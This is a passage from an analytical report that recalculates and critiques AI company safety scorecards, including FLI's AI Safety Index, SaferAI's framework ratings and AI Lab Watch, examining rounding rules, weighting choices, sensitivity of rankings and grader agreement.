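The overall scores are consistent with FLI rounding domain scores down to a letter, but not with rounding to the nearest letter. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, Meta's overall score could be at most 1.26 and Z.ai's at most 0.82, but the published scores are 1.32 and 0.88. With rounding down, the limits are 1.47 and 1.07, and all nine published scores fall within the ranges that their letters allow (calculated here).

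A printed F can therefore stand for a score above zero. Mistral's score of 0.33 is equivalent to about 1.98 points over six domains. Its D- for information sharing accounts for less than 1.0 of these, so its five Fs must average about 0.2. At least one reviewer must have given Mistral a grade above F in a domain where the table shows an F.

Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, but Anthropic does not dominate OpenAI on the unrounded scores. Both have a C+ for risk assessment, where the full report from the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI ahead because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Anthropic leads in the other five domains. Someone who cared almost entirely about risk assessment could therefore rank OpenAI first.

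Anthropic still leads with equal weights. Because the letter grades are rounded down, Anthropic's five best domain scores are at least 3.3, 3.0, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.3, while OpenAI's are below 3.0, 2.7, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.3. Both companies are weakest in existential safety, where both get a D+ but the report puts Anthropic ahead. Anthropic therefore has sorted dominance on the unrounded domain scores as well, regardless of the exact size of OpenAI's lead in risk assessment.

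In the winter 2025 edition, six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had the best score in every domain. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same letter grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, but Anthropic's scores were higher before rounding.

#### Why Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same letter in five domains. In the sixth, governance, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai has an F. Alibaba Cloud therefore dominates Z.ai on the letters, but Z.ai has the higher average score, 0.88 against 0.87. This can happen without an arithmetic error. The domain scores below are invented, but they fit every published letter and both published averages.

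| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | Letters after rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.40 | 0.30 | F and F |
| Current harms | 1.85 | 1.85 | C- and C- |
| Safety frameworks | 0.90 | 0.90 | D- and D- |
| Existential safety | 0.25 | 0.20 | F and F |
| Governance | 0.60 | 0.85 | F and D- |
| Information sharing | 1.28 | 1.12 | D and D |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.87 | |

With these figures, rounding down to letter grades hides Z.ai's leads in three domains but shows Alibaba Cloud's lead in one, because only in that domain does a letter boundary fall between their scores. Whatever the real figures are, Z.ai must have scored higher than Alibaba Cloud in at least one domain where both received the same letter.

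Information sharing is a likely candidate. The Future of Life Institute describes Z.ai as "more transparent than its Chinese peers", and Z.ai answered FLI's survey while Alibaba Cloud didn't. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain.

Neither order deserves much confidence, and a tie for fifth place would describe the evidence better. At most seven reviewers graded each domain, so if one reviewer had given Alibaba Cloud a D- instead of an F in one domain, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.7 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.017, which is more than the published gap.

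### How many companies fail

FLI also converts the overall scores into letters, and these letters again fit rounding down. Its note on grading calls the usual letter values "grade boundaries", which makes sense if a company has to reach a letter's value to get that letter. The table shows the letters that other rules would have given the same nine scores. The last two columns use the whole-letter key from FLI's web page.

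| Company | Score | Rounded down (as published) | Nearest letter | Whole letters, rounded down | Whole letters, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
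| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |
| Number of Fs | | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

One of FLI's main findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem, because three companies failed, "one each from the US (xAI), China (DeepSeek), and Europe (Mistral)". Axios repeated the count. Only the first rule in the table produces one failure per region. Rounding to the nearest letter leaves Mistral as the only failure, 0.02 below the halfway point between F and D- (0.35). If scores are rounded down to whole letters, all three Chinese companies fail.

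The broader point about global safety could still be right. Four of the six lowest-ranked companies are from outside the US, and even the best American companies got a D+ or worse for existential safety. But these facts come from the domain grades and would be the same if no company had failed overall.

Rounding down is reasonable, since a reader may want a C+ to mean that the company reached the C+ standard. But it has a large effect at the bottom of this scale, where the step from F to D- is wide and a company needs an average of at least 0.7 to avoid an F. xAI fell short by 0.05, about what a rise of one ordinary letter step in a single domain would add to its overall score.

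Averaging the printed domain letters, which are already rounded, and then rounding the result down would be even harsher. It would produce five Fs, because Alibaba Cloud's letters average 0.68 and Z.ai's average 0.57.

FLI seems to have rounded scores down to a letter grade from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Google DeepMind a D+ for a score of 1.55 and Meta an F for 0.65, although the nearest grades were C- and D-. By this report's count, all 30 overall grades in the four editions so far are consistent with rounding down, and 15 of them differ from the nearest grade.

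In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that both Chinese companies in the index had failed, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) with a score of 0.62 and DeepSeek with 0.37. This earlier headline also depended on the rule, because rounding to the nearest letter would have given both companies a D- and left that edition without any overall F.

### Trends between the two latest editions

The summer 2026 scorecard uses arrows to show how each company's overall letter grade changed since winter 2025. The changes in the underlying scores and ranks look rather different.

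| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Change | Overall letter | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+, unchanged | 1st to 1st |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C+ to C | 2nd to 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C, unchanged | 3rd to 3rd |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D to F | 4th to 7th |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D to D- | 5th to 5th |
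| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D to D+ | 6th to 4th |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | D to F | 7th to 8th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D-, unchanged | 8th to 6th |

OpenAI gets a downward arrow for losing 0.03 because its score fell below 2.3, the boundary for a C+. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud nearly four times as much, but neither has an arrow. Under the nearest-letter rule, OpenAI would have had a C+ in both editions. A change of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI's safety declined.

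Changes in rank can also be misleading. DeepSeek's score fell the most, but the company dropped only one place. Alibaba Cloud rose two places, as many as Meta, even though its own score fell.

For the leading companies, even the direction of change is uncertain, because rounding to letter grades can turn a small fall into a small rise. Google DeepMind's domain letters average 1.88 in winter and 1.95 in summer, but its published score fell by 0.07. Anthropic's letters improved in four domains and got worse in two, raising their average from 2.50 to 2.55, but its published score fell by 0.01 (averages calculated here from the published grades).

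#### Who was fourth in winter 2025

In its summary of the latest trends, FLI singles out xAI, which "dropped from 4th to 7th place". In winter, the companies in fourth to eighth place were only 0.19 points apart, with scores from 1.17 to 0.98. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave the five companies these letter grades. The equal-steps column counts F as 0, D- as 1, D as 2 and so on, and adds up the six domains.

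| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Total with equal steps | Average on FLI's values | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | D | F | D+ | F | D | C | 12 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D+ | D | D- | F | D | C- | 12 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F | D | D- | 11 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | D+ | F | F | D | C- | 11 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
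| Alibaba Cloud | D | D+ | F | F | D+ | D+ | 11 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Which company ranks fourth depends on the scores used. If the letter grades are evenly spaced, xAI and Z.ai tie for fourth. With FLI's own values for the letters, Z.ai is fourth and xAI ties with Meta for fifth. In the published scores, xAI is fourth.

The sorted grades show why the first two answers differ. xAI has C, D+, D, D, F, F and Z.ai has C-, D+, D, D, D-, F. The lists differ only at the first and fifth positions, so xAI has the higher average of letters exactly when the step from C- to C is larger than the step from F to D-. FLI's values make these steps 0.3 and 0.7, so Z.ai has the higher average. The published scores put xAI ahead again because rounding had removed about 1.72 points in total from its domain scores and 1.02 from Z.ai's.

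None of the ten pairs among these five companies shows domain-by-domain dominance, and only three show sorted dominance (xAI over DeepSeek, Z.ai over Meta, and Z.ai over DeepSeek). In the whole winter edition, 17 of 28 pairs show domain-by-domain dominance, compared with 31 of 36 in summer. Depending on the values assigned to the letters, xAI could place anywhere from fourth to seventh in the winter edition. It places fifth on FLI's own scale. Seventh place is unlikely because the steps from F to D- and from D to D+ would each have to be larger than the whole distance from D+ to C, which spans two steps.

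Meta's rise depends less on how the letter grades are scaled. In winter, Z.ai's sorted grades beat Meta's, so Meta ranked fifth at best. In summer, Meta's grades put it fourth under every rescaling, so it rose at least one place.

#### Whether xAI got worse

It is uncertain how many places xAI lost, but its grades fell in four domains between the two editions: from D to D- for risk assessment, D+ to D for safety frameworks, D to F for governance and C to D for information sharing. It stayed at F in the other two. Because no grade rose, no rescaling that keeps the grades in order can turn this into an improvement. If xAI had kept its winter score of 1.17, it would have ranked fifth in summer, behind Meta.

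But FLI added two indicators to the current harms domain between the two editions, one on serious safety incidents and how companies responded to them, the other on military use of AI. This could have lowered the score of xAI, which one reviewer criticised over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children. However, xAI got an F for current harms in both editions, so its unrounded score there must have fallen by less than 0.7, if it fell at all. That would lower its overall score by less than 0.12. At least 0.40 of the 0.52 that xAI lost must therefore have come from the other domains, which kept the same number of indicators.

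The panel also changed. According to the Future of Life Institute's winter web page, eight people graded that edition. Six of them also served on the summer panel, which added Robert Trager but did not include Dylan Hadfield-Menell or Jessica Newman. FLI describes the panel as largely unchanged, but the changes could matter if those three reviewers graded xAI in several domains. A uniformly stricter panel would have lowered every company's scores, but the top three companies' scores hardly moved and Meta's rose. The panel could still have become stricter with companies that publish little.

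The companies that answered FLI's survey also changed. xAI answered only in winter, and Meta only in summer, after FLI had advised it in winter to take part. xAI's grades then fell and Meta's rose in the domains where the survey matters most. In information sharing, xAI went from C to D and Meta from D- to D+. In governance, xAI went from D to F and Meta from D to D+.

The index counts answering the survey as an indicator of information sharing, so a lower grade in that domain is fair for a company that doesn't answer. The same reasoning doesn't apply to governance, where the survey asks about whistleblowing policies and a company that doesn't answer leaves reviewers with less evidence about any policies it has. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that relying on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Some of xAI's fall and Meta's rise may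 therefore reflect what they told FLI, though xAI's lower grades for risk assessment and its safety framework are harder to explain this way.

xAI received lower letter grades than six months earlier, and Meta now has better grades than xAI in every domain except existential safety, where both have an F. The winter grades are not precise enough to justify the phrase "from fourth to seventh".

### The averaging that outsiders can't repeat

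All these tests start from domain letters, each of which is a rounded average of the reviewers' grades. The numerical values assigned to the letters may therefore already have affected the published table.

Suppose three reviewers grade two companies on governance. The first company gets D, D and F, and the second gets D-, D- and D-.

| Values of F, D- and D | First company (D, D, F) | Second company (D-, D-, D-) | Higher average |
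|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.7, 1.0 (FLI) | 0.67, printed as F | 0.70, printed as D- | Second |
| 0, 1, 2 (equal steps) | 1.33, printed as D- | 1.00, printed as D- | First |

With FLI's values, the scorecard would give the first company an F and the second a D-, even though two of the three reviewers preferred the first. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have these same letters, respectively, for governance. A reader who tested the printed letters for dominance would find the second company ahead under every rescaling. That result would be correct for those letters, but the test would not show that another set of values could have produced different letters.

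The 31 ordered pairs and the complete sorted order hold for FLI's published letter grades. Whether they would also hold if the reviewers' own grades were rescaled is unknown, because FLI keeps those grades confidential. It is hard to imagine reviewers' grades that would reverse a pair as far apart as Anthropic and Mistral under any plausible scale, but easy to imagine grades that would reorder Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

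FLI could make the test possible without naming reviewers by publishing how many of them gave each letter to each company in each domain. Suppose two companies had the same number of reviewers in every domain, and at least as many reviewers gave the first company each grade or higher. The first company's lead would then no longer depend on the values of the letters at any stage. For trends, FLI could also publish averages from the six people who served on both panels, using only the domains that each of them graded both times.

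## Changing the weights and comparing the scorecards

Unlike FLI, SaferAI publishes every score and weight used in its averages, so anyone can recalculate its ratings of twelve safety frameworks.

### What the weights decide

The table gives SaferAI's percentage scores in its four domains. The first column comes from the appendix of SaferAI's paper and the next three from the paper's revised text. The two averages are this report's own calculations. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores.

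| Company | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Governance | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
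| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.8 | 7.4 |

In 33 of the 66 pairs, one company's rounded scores are at least as high as the other's in every domain. The order of the other 33 pairs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, depends on how much each domain counts. With FLI's letter grades, one company matched or beat the other in every domain in 31 of 36 pairs.

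Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points in governance and by 3 in risk treatment, and trails by 6 and 7 in the other two domains. Suppose governance has a weight of g and the other three domains share the rest equally. Across those three, Anthropic averages 29.3 and OpenAI 32.7, so Anthropic's overall lead is 14g − 3.33(1 − g). This is positive only if g is more than about 19%, which isn't far below SaferAI's weight of 25%. Giving risk identification 40% and each of the others 20% also puts OpenAI first, by 33.0 to 32.6.

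The medians don't separate the two companies either. Taking the point halfway between the two middle scores, both have a median of 33.5.

Meta and Google DeepMind are just as close. Meta is ahead in three domains, but Google DeepMind leads by 7 points in risk treatment, which covers safeguards. Google DeepMind ranks higher if risk treatment counts for more than about 34% of the total score and the other domains share the rest equally. A reader might well give risk treatment that much weight if they think safeguards do more to prevent harm than the other domains do.

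OpenAI also comes out ahead under the geometric mean, which rewards even scores. Its four scores lie between 28 and 38, while Anthropic's run from 21 to 49. But the geometric mean depends on where the scale sets zero. Adding 25 points to every score leaves the differences unchanged but puts Anthropic back in front. SaferAI's zero means that a framework doesn't mention a topic, which is a natural zero for text but not obviously one for safety.

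### Checking SaferAI's arithmetic

Most of the arithmetic is correct, but there are two errors. A harmless one affects SaferAI's score for assurance processes, its term for measures against losing control of a model. The stated weights for the score's three criteria are 40, 40 and 20%, but the printed scores for all twelve companies fit weights of 33, 40 and 20%, which add up to 93%. Correcting this would add less than 0.1 point to any company's overall score (calculated here).

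The other slip affects one of the paper's arguments. SaferAI calculates what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion. The revised text puts this ceiling at 28% for analysis and evaluation, which is OpenAI's own score. In the appendix, the two halves of that domain have ceilings of 23% and 48% and weights of 35% and 65%, so the ceiling for the whole domain should be about 39%. The abstract seems to use the right figure, since its overall ceiling of 54% fits 39% in this domain, while the text's 51% fits 28%.

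SaferAI compares the ceilings with the median company to see how much companies could gain by copying one another. The gap for analysis and evaluation is 11 points with the printed ceiling and 22 with the corrected one. SaferAI suggests that this gap is small because good methods in this area may not exist yet. The corrected gap is still the smallest of the four, but it is twice as large as the printed one, so it gives that explanation less support.

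#### Scores that moved between versions

SaferAI changed several scores when it revised the paper. In analysis and evaluation, OpenAI rose from 25 to 28%, Google DeepMind rose from 18 to 21%, and Meta fell from 30 to 27%. In governance, OpenAI fell from 39 to 35%, G42 lost 4 points, Microsoft and xAI lost 3 each, and Google DeepMind lost 1. The appendix of the revised paper still has the old scores.

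OpenAI's and Meta's scores in the analysis and evaluation domain changed because of one criterion, whether a company would pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. On that criterion, OpenAI rose from 25% to 50% and Meta fell from 75% to 50%. The criterion makes up 13% of the domain, so each one-grade change moved the company's domain score by 3.25 points. Together, the two changes moved the domain lead from Meta to OpenAI.

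The paper says that xAI and Google DeepMind released new versions of their frameworks during the analysis. It doesn't mention new versions from OpenAI, Meta, G42 or Microsoft, so their scores probably changed because the scorers reconsidered the same text. Such changes are normal in careful scoring, but they show that a one-point lead means little.

Anthropic's overall score fell from 35% to 34%, although its four printed domain scores did not change. Calculating the score from the criteria in the appendix gives 34.7%, while averaging the four rounded domain scores gives 34.25%. The drop may be due only to rounding at a different stage.

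### The distances between SaferAI's seven values

SaferAI's values are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The two middle steps are 25 percentage points each and the first and last are 10, so moving from a sparse treatment of a topic to an adequate one counts two and a half times as much in SaferAI's averages as moving from silence to a bare mention. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of unevenness, where 0 means equal steps, this scale scores 0.17, compared with about 0.09 for FLI's letters (calculated here).

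Spacing the seven values equally would make them 0, 16.7, 33.3, 50, 66.7, 83.3 and 100. The grades would stay in the same order, but xAI and G42 would change places in risk identification. The table lists their grades from SaferAI's appendix and each criterion's share of the domain, calculated from the published weights.

| Criterion | Share of domain | xAI | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the known risks | 20% | 50 | 25 |
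| Justifies the risks it leaves out | 20% | 0 | 25 |
| Searches for unknown risks internally | 14% | 0 | 10 |
| Has outsiders search for unknown risks | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes models of how harm could occur | 16% | 50 | 10 |
| Defines its risk modelling method precisely | 11.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Feeds test findings back into those models | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Puts severe and probable risks first | 2.4% | 10 | 10 |
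| Has outsiders check the models | 8% | 50 | 50 |
| **Score with SaferAI's values** | | **22.2** | **17.2** |
| **Score with equal steps** | | **22.4** | **22.7** |

Equal steps between grades erase xAI's five-point lead over G42, because they make low grades worth more and G42 has several low grades where xAI has zeros. The same change moves Amazon above Magic and Naver above Microsoft. OpenAI stays ahead of Anthropic in this domain, but its lead falls from 6.0 to 3.1 points.

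Rescoring all the criteria for the top two companies has a smaller effect. On the appendix scores, Anthropic leads OpenAI overall by 34.7 to 33.5 with SaferAI's values and by 36.9 to 35.0 with equal steps. OpenAI would lead only if the step from 50 to 75 were nearly four times as large as each of the other five (calculated here). Anthropic's first place is therefore fairly safe from rescaling if the domains keep equal weights, but much less safe from a change in those weights.

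### Varying several choices at once

Testing one choice at a time can miss reversals that appear only when two choices change together. Researchers who build composite indicators, such as indices of development or innovation, check for these with sensitivity analysis, a standard method that the OECD recommends in its handbook on the subject. They list every choice someone could reasonably have made differently, such as the weights, the averaging formula and the indicators to include. Then they recalculate the index for many combinations, often thousands drawn at random, and report the range of ranks each country or company receives. Michaela Saisana and colleagues have applied the method to world university rankings.

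A small version for SaferAI's ratings needs only ten rankings, from five sets of weights used with both the plain average and the geometric mean. One set weights the four domains equally. Each of the other sets gives a different domain 40% and the remaining three 20% each. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the domain scores in the first table.

| Company | Place with equal weights and plain average | Range over ten rankings |
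|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Meta | 4 | 3–5 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4–7 |
| Amazon | 6 (tied) | 5–7 |
| Microsoft | 6 (tied) | 5–9 |
| xAI | 8 | 6–9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8–9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10–11 |
| Naver | 11 | 10–11 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 |

OpenAI comes first in five of the ten rankings and Anthropic in four. In the remaining one, the geometric mean with extra weight on risk treatment, they are too close to rank using rounded scores. "Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead" is therefore a better summary of these ratings than "Anthropic is first". All ten rankings have the same top two and bottom three companies, though the order within these groups is less stable.

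Microsoft's rank varies the most. It scores 28% for risk treatment but only 7% for risk identification, so its rank depends on how much the higher score can offset the lower one. Companies with similar scores across categories, such as NVIDIA, hardly change rank.

The ranges aren't probabilities, and they depend on which alternatives the analyst allows. Allowing weights from 0 to 100% would make them much wider. The ranges are also calculated as if every grade were correct, so they leave out the kind of regrading that moved OpenAI and Meta.

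Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, present an AI safety index that grades models on 19 public tests covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Readers can switch between a model's average result and its worst result on each test item. Across 18 models, the worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than the averages, and switching can change the order of the models.

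Readers can also choose how much a model's general ability counts against it, on the reasoning that a more capable model can do more harm. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight the reader sets. In an invented example, one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 60 and 20. The first model wins by 80 to 60 when w is 0 but loses by 57 to 69 when w is 0.5. They tie when w is about 0.29. Neither ranking is wrong, because the weight changes what the formula measures. At 0 it measures how readily a model behaves harmfully, and as w rises it increasingly measures how weak the model is.

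In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Emmerson and colleagues recruited people who were easy to reach and asked them to rate their own understanding, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. Still, they suggest that readers won't learn a score's limits from a slider alone.

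### Why scorecards disagree

Five companies appear in four of the scorecards. The table shows each company's score and, in brackets, its place among the five. The Future of Life Institute scores are from summer 2026, and Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scores are from July 2025.

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Emmerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 34% (1) | 27% (1) | 73.5 (1) |
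| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) | 67.5 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) | 50.9 (4) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 21% (3) | 5% (4) | 33.9 (5) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5) | 16% (5) | 3% (5) | 59.6 (3) |

Anthropic comes first on all four, but Google DeepMind ranges from second to fourth and xAI from third to last. ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance for investors, show similar disagreement on a much larger scale. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Credit ratings correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues point out that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while ESG performance depends on values that differ and change. AI safety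 is closer to ESG performance in this respect.

#### Scope, measurement and weights

Two raters can disagree for three reasons. They may cover different topics (scope), such as when only one considers lobbying. They may assess the same topic with different indicators (measurement), such as when one judges how a firm treats its workers by staff turnover and the other by court cases. Or they may give the topics different importance (weights).

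To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weights, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each published rating from its category scores. The estimates reproduced the ratings with an accuracy of 79 to 99%, which was good enough to change one of the three factors at a time. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence between ratings, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

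These shares depend partly on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, none would have matched, and all the disagreement would have counted as differences in scope. A different set of categories, from an accounting standards body, gave results consistent with those from their own categories.

The percentages can't carry over directly to AI scorecards, which cover a handful of companies and lack the common data needed for such a regression. But the three-way split helps explain why AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind far above Meta while SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead.

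Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so it would rank above Meta under any weights.

| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing models from scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
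| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **21%** | **5%** | **16.4** |

The last column is this report's own calculation from the published scores and weights. Safety research is a clear difference in scope, because SaferAI grades only the contents of a company's framework. It accounts for about a quarter of the gap, and Google DeepMind would still be far ahead without it.

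Risk assessment contributes almost half the gap, and this part looks more like a difference in what was measured. AI Lab Watch asks whether a company has run good tests for dangerous abilities, and gives Google DeepMind 29% and Meta 1%. SaferAI asks how well the company's framework describes the tests it will run, and gives them 24% and 20%. A company's plan can be much better or worse than its testing. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) says that 100% on SaferAI's scale means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI graded only the documents, but a reader could easily take that description to mean it had assessed what companies do in practice.

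The age of the evidence also matters, since AI Lab Watch's scores and FLI's are almost a year apart. Berg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ratings from the same year.

Weights do matter in SaferAI's ratings, because Meta leads by only one point. This is consistent with the 6% in the ESG study, which measures how much weights contribute to disagreement across hundreds of firms, most of which aren't nearly tied. When two companies are almost level, even a minor source of disagreement can change their order.

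Differences in scope also explain most of what is odd about xAI's rankings. Emmerson and colleagues test how models behave, while the other three scorecards mainly cover what companies do and publish. Their index covers the same nine companies as FLI's, and the two rank 29 of the 36 pairs of companies in the same order. By this report's count, four of the seven disagreements involve xAI, which is third in one index and seventh in the other. A company could plausibly have weak policies and a model that does fairly well on these tests. The behavior tests are therefore more relevant to someone choosing a model to use, and the other scorecards to someone deciding which company to trust with a more powerful one.

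#### Impressions that spread between categories

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who gave a firm a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This rater effect, or halo effect, explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they controlled for firm and category.

A halo effect, in which a good impression of a company raises all its grades, could easily arise in AI scorecards. Stein-Perlman, working alone, graded every company in every category and called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". At SaferAI, one researcher did the first scoring for three of the four domains, though two others then reviewed the scores. If there is a halo effect, domain-by-domain dominance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grades in different domains partly reflect the same opinion.

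The scorecards aren't fully independent either. FLI has given its reviewers SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch's scores as evidence. So when FLI and SaferAI both put Anthropic first, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Disagreements are more informative. For example, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-, while SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind.

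Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making all ESG raters use the same method, because it would lock in an imperfect measure, let firms learn to manipulate it and discourage anyone from improving it. They also argue that conflicting ratings still carry information, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. The argument against a single standard seems to apply at least as well to AI safety, where the important practices change every year.

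Comparing the scorecards also tests Anthropic's lead over OpenAI better than any single scorecard does. Anthropic scores higher in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all four risk categories in the index by Emmerson and colleagues, and its six letter grades from FLI are all at least as high as OpenAI's. Changing the weights can reverse the two companies' order only in SaferAI's ratings. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic did better on most of what these groups grade, but can still doubt that its written framework is better.

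### When the indicators change

The same three sources of disagreement can make two editions of one scorecard differ. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the 2025 edition added indicators on topics such as how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and it scored some companies for the first time, so the drop alone doesn't show that companies became less open.

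New indicators alone could change a company's score considerably. Suppose a company satisfied 58 of the 100 indicators in 2024, including 35 of the 60 that the index later kept and 23 of the 40 that it replaced. If it satisfies the same 35 a year later and 5 of the 40 new ones, its score falls to 40, even though it hasn't withdrawn any disclosures. Adding new companies can also lower the average. If a company with xAI's score of 14 joined twelve that average 58, the average would fall to 54.6.

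The published averages show that the typical company satisfied 40 of the indicators that Wan and colleagues considered important in 2025, and they can be used to compare companies within that edition. On their own, they don't show that transparency fell, let alone that it fell by 18 points. Measuring the change would require comparing only the companies that appear in both editions, on only the indicators that kept the same wording and the same standard for a yes.

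An index eventually has to change its indicators, because an indicator no longer distinguishes companies once they all satisfy it, and new risks need new questions. It can still let readers compare scores across years by publishing two figures for a few years, one based on the current indicators and one based on those that haven't changed.

SaferAI's ratings have a similar break. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in SaferAI's first round in 2024, but the first round also counted research papers and the reports that companies publish with their models. SaferAI then restricted the ratings to safety frameworks, partly because the broader approach could favour large companies that publish a lot. A company whose papers were better than its framework would have scored lower in the second round even if neither had changed.

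Comparing two versions of the same document avoids this problem. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI may give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. The February version also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, while the August version says "we may notify". Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and the next version dropped the number. Both companies could have had good reasons, and their internal practice may not have changed, but these written commitments became weaker, whatever numbers or weights a scorecard gives them.

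## How far graders agree

The recalculations so far changed the numbers and weights attached to the grades but kept the grades themselves. Another grader might have graded the same evidence differently. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent graders of the same evidence give the same grades, or at least put the companies in the same order. Agreement rates are available for the transparency index and the White House study. They are high enough to distinguish the best companies from the worst, but not companies ranked next to each other.

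### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cells that two scorers graded the same, where a cell is one company's result on one indicator. It is easy to understand, but chance agreement inflates it. If two scorers ignore the evidence and each independently say yes to a random 5% of companies and no to the rest, they agree 90.5% of the time on average (0.95² + 0.05²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

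κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each scorer assigned grades at random but kept the same overall rate for each grade. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the scorers agree only as often as expected by chance. It works badly when nearly every company gets the same grade. All sixteen companies in the White House study got the point for reporting what their models can do. If both scorers gave the point every time, they agreed perfectly, but pₑ was also 1, so kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

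With letter grades, plain kappa treats a dispute between an A and a B like one between an A and an F. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more:

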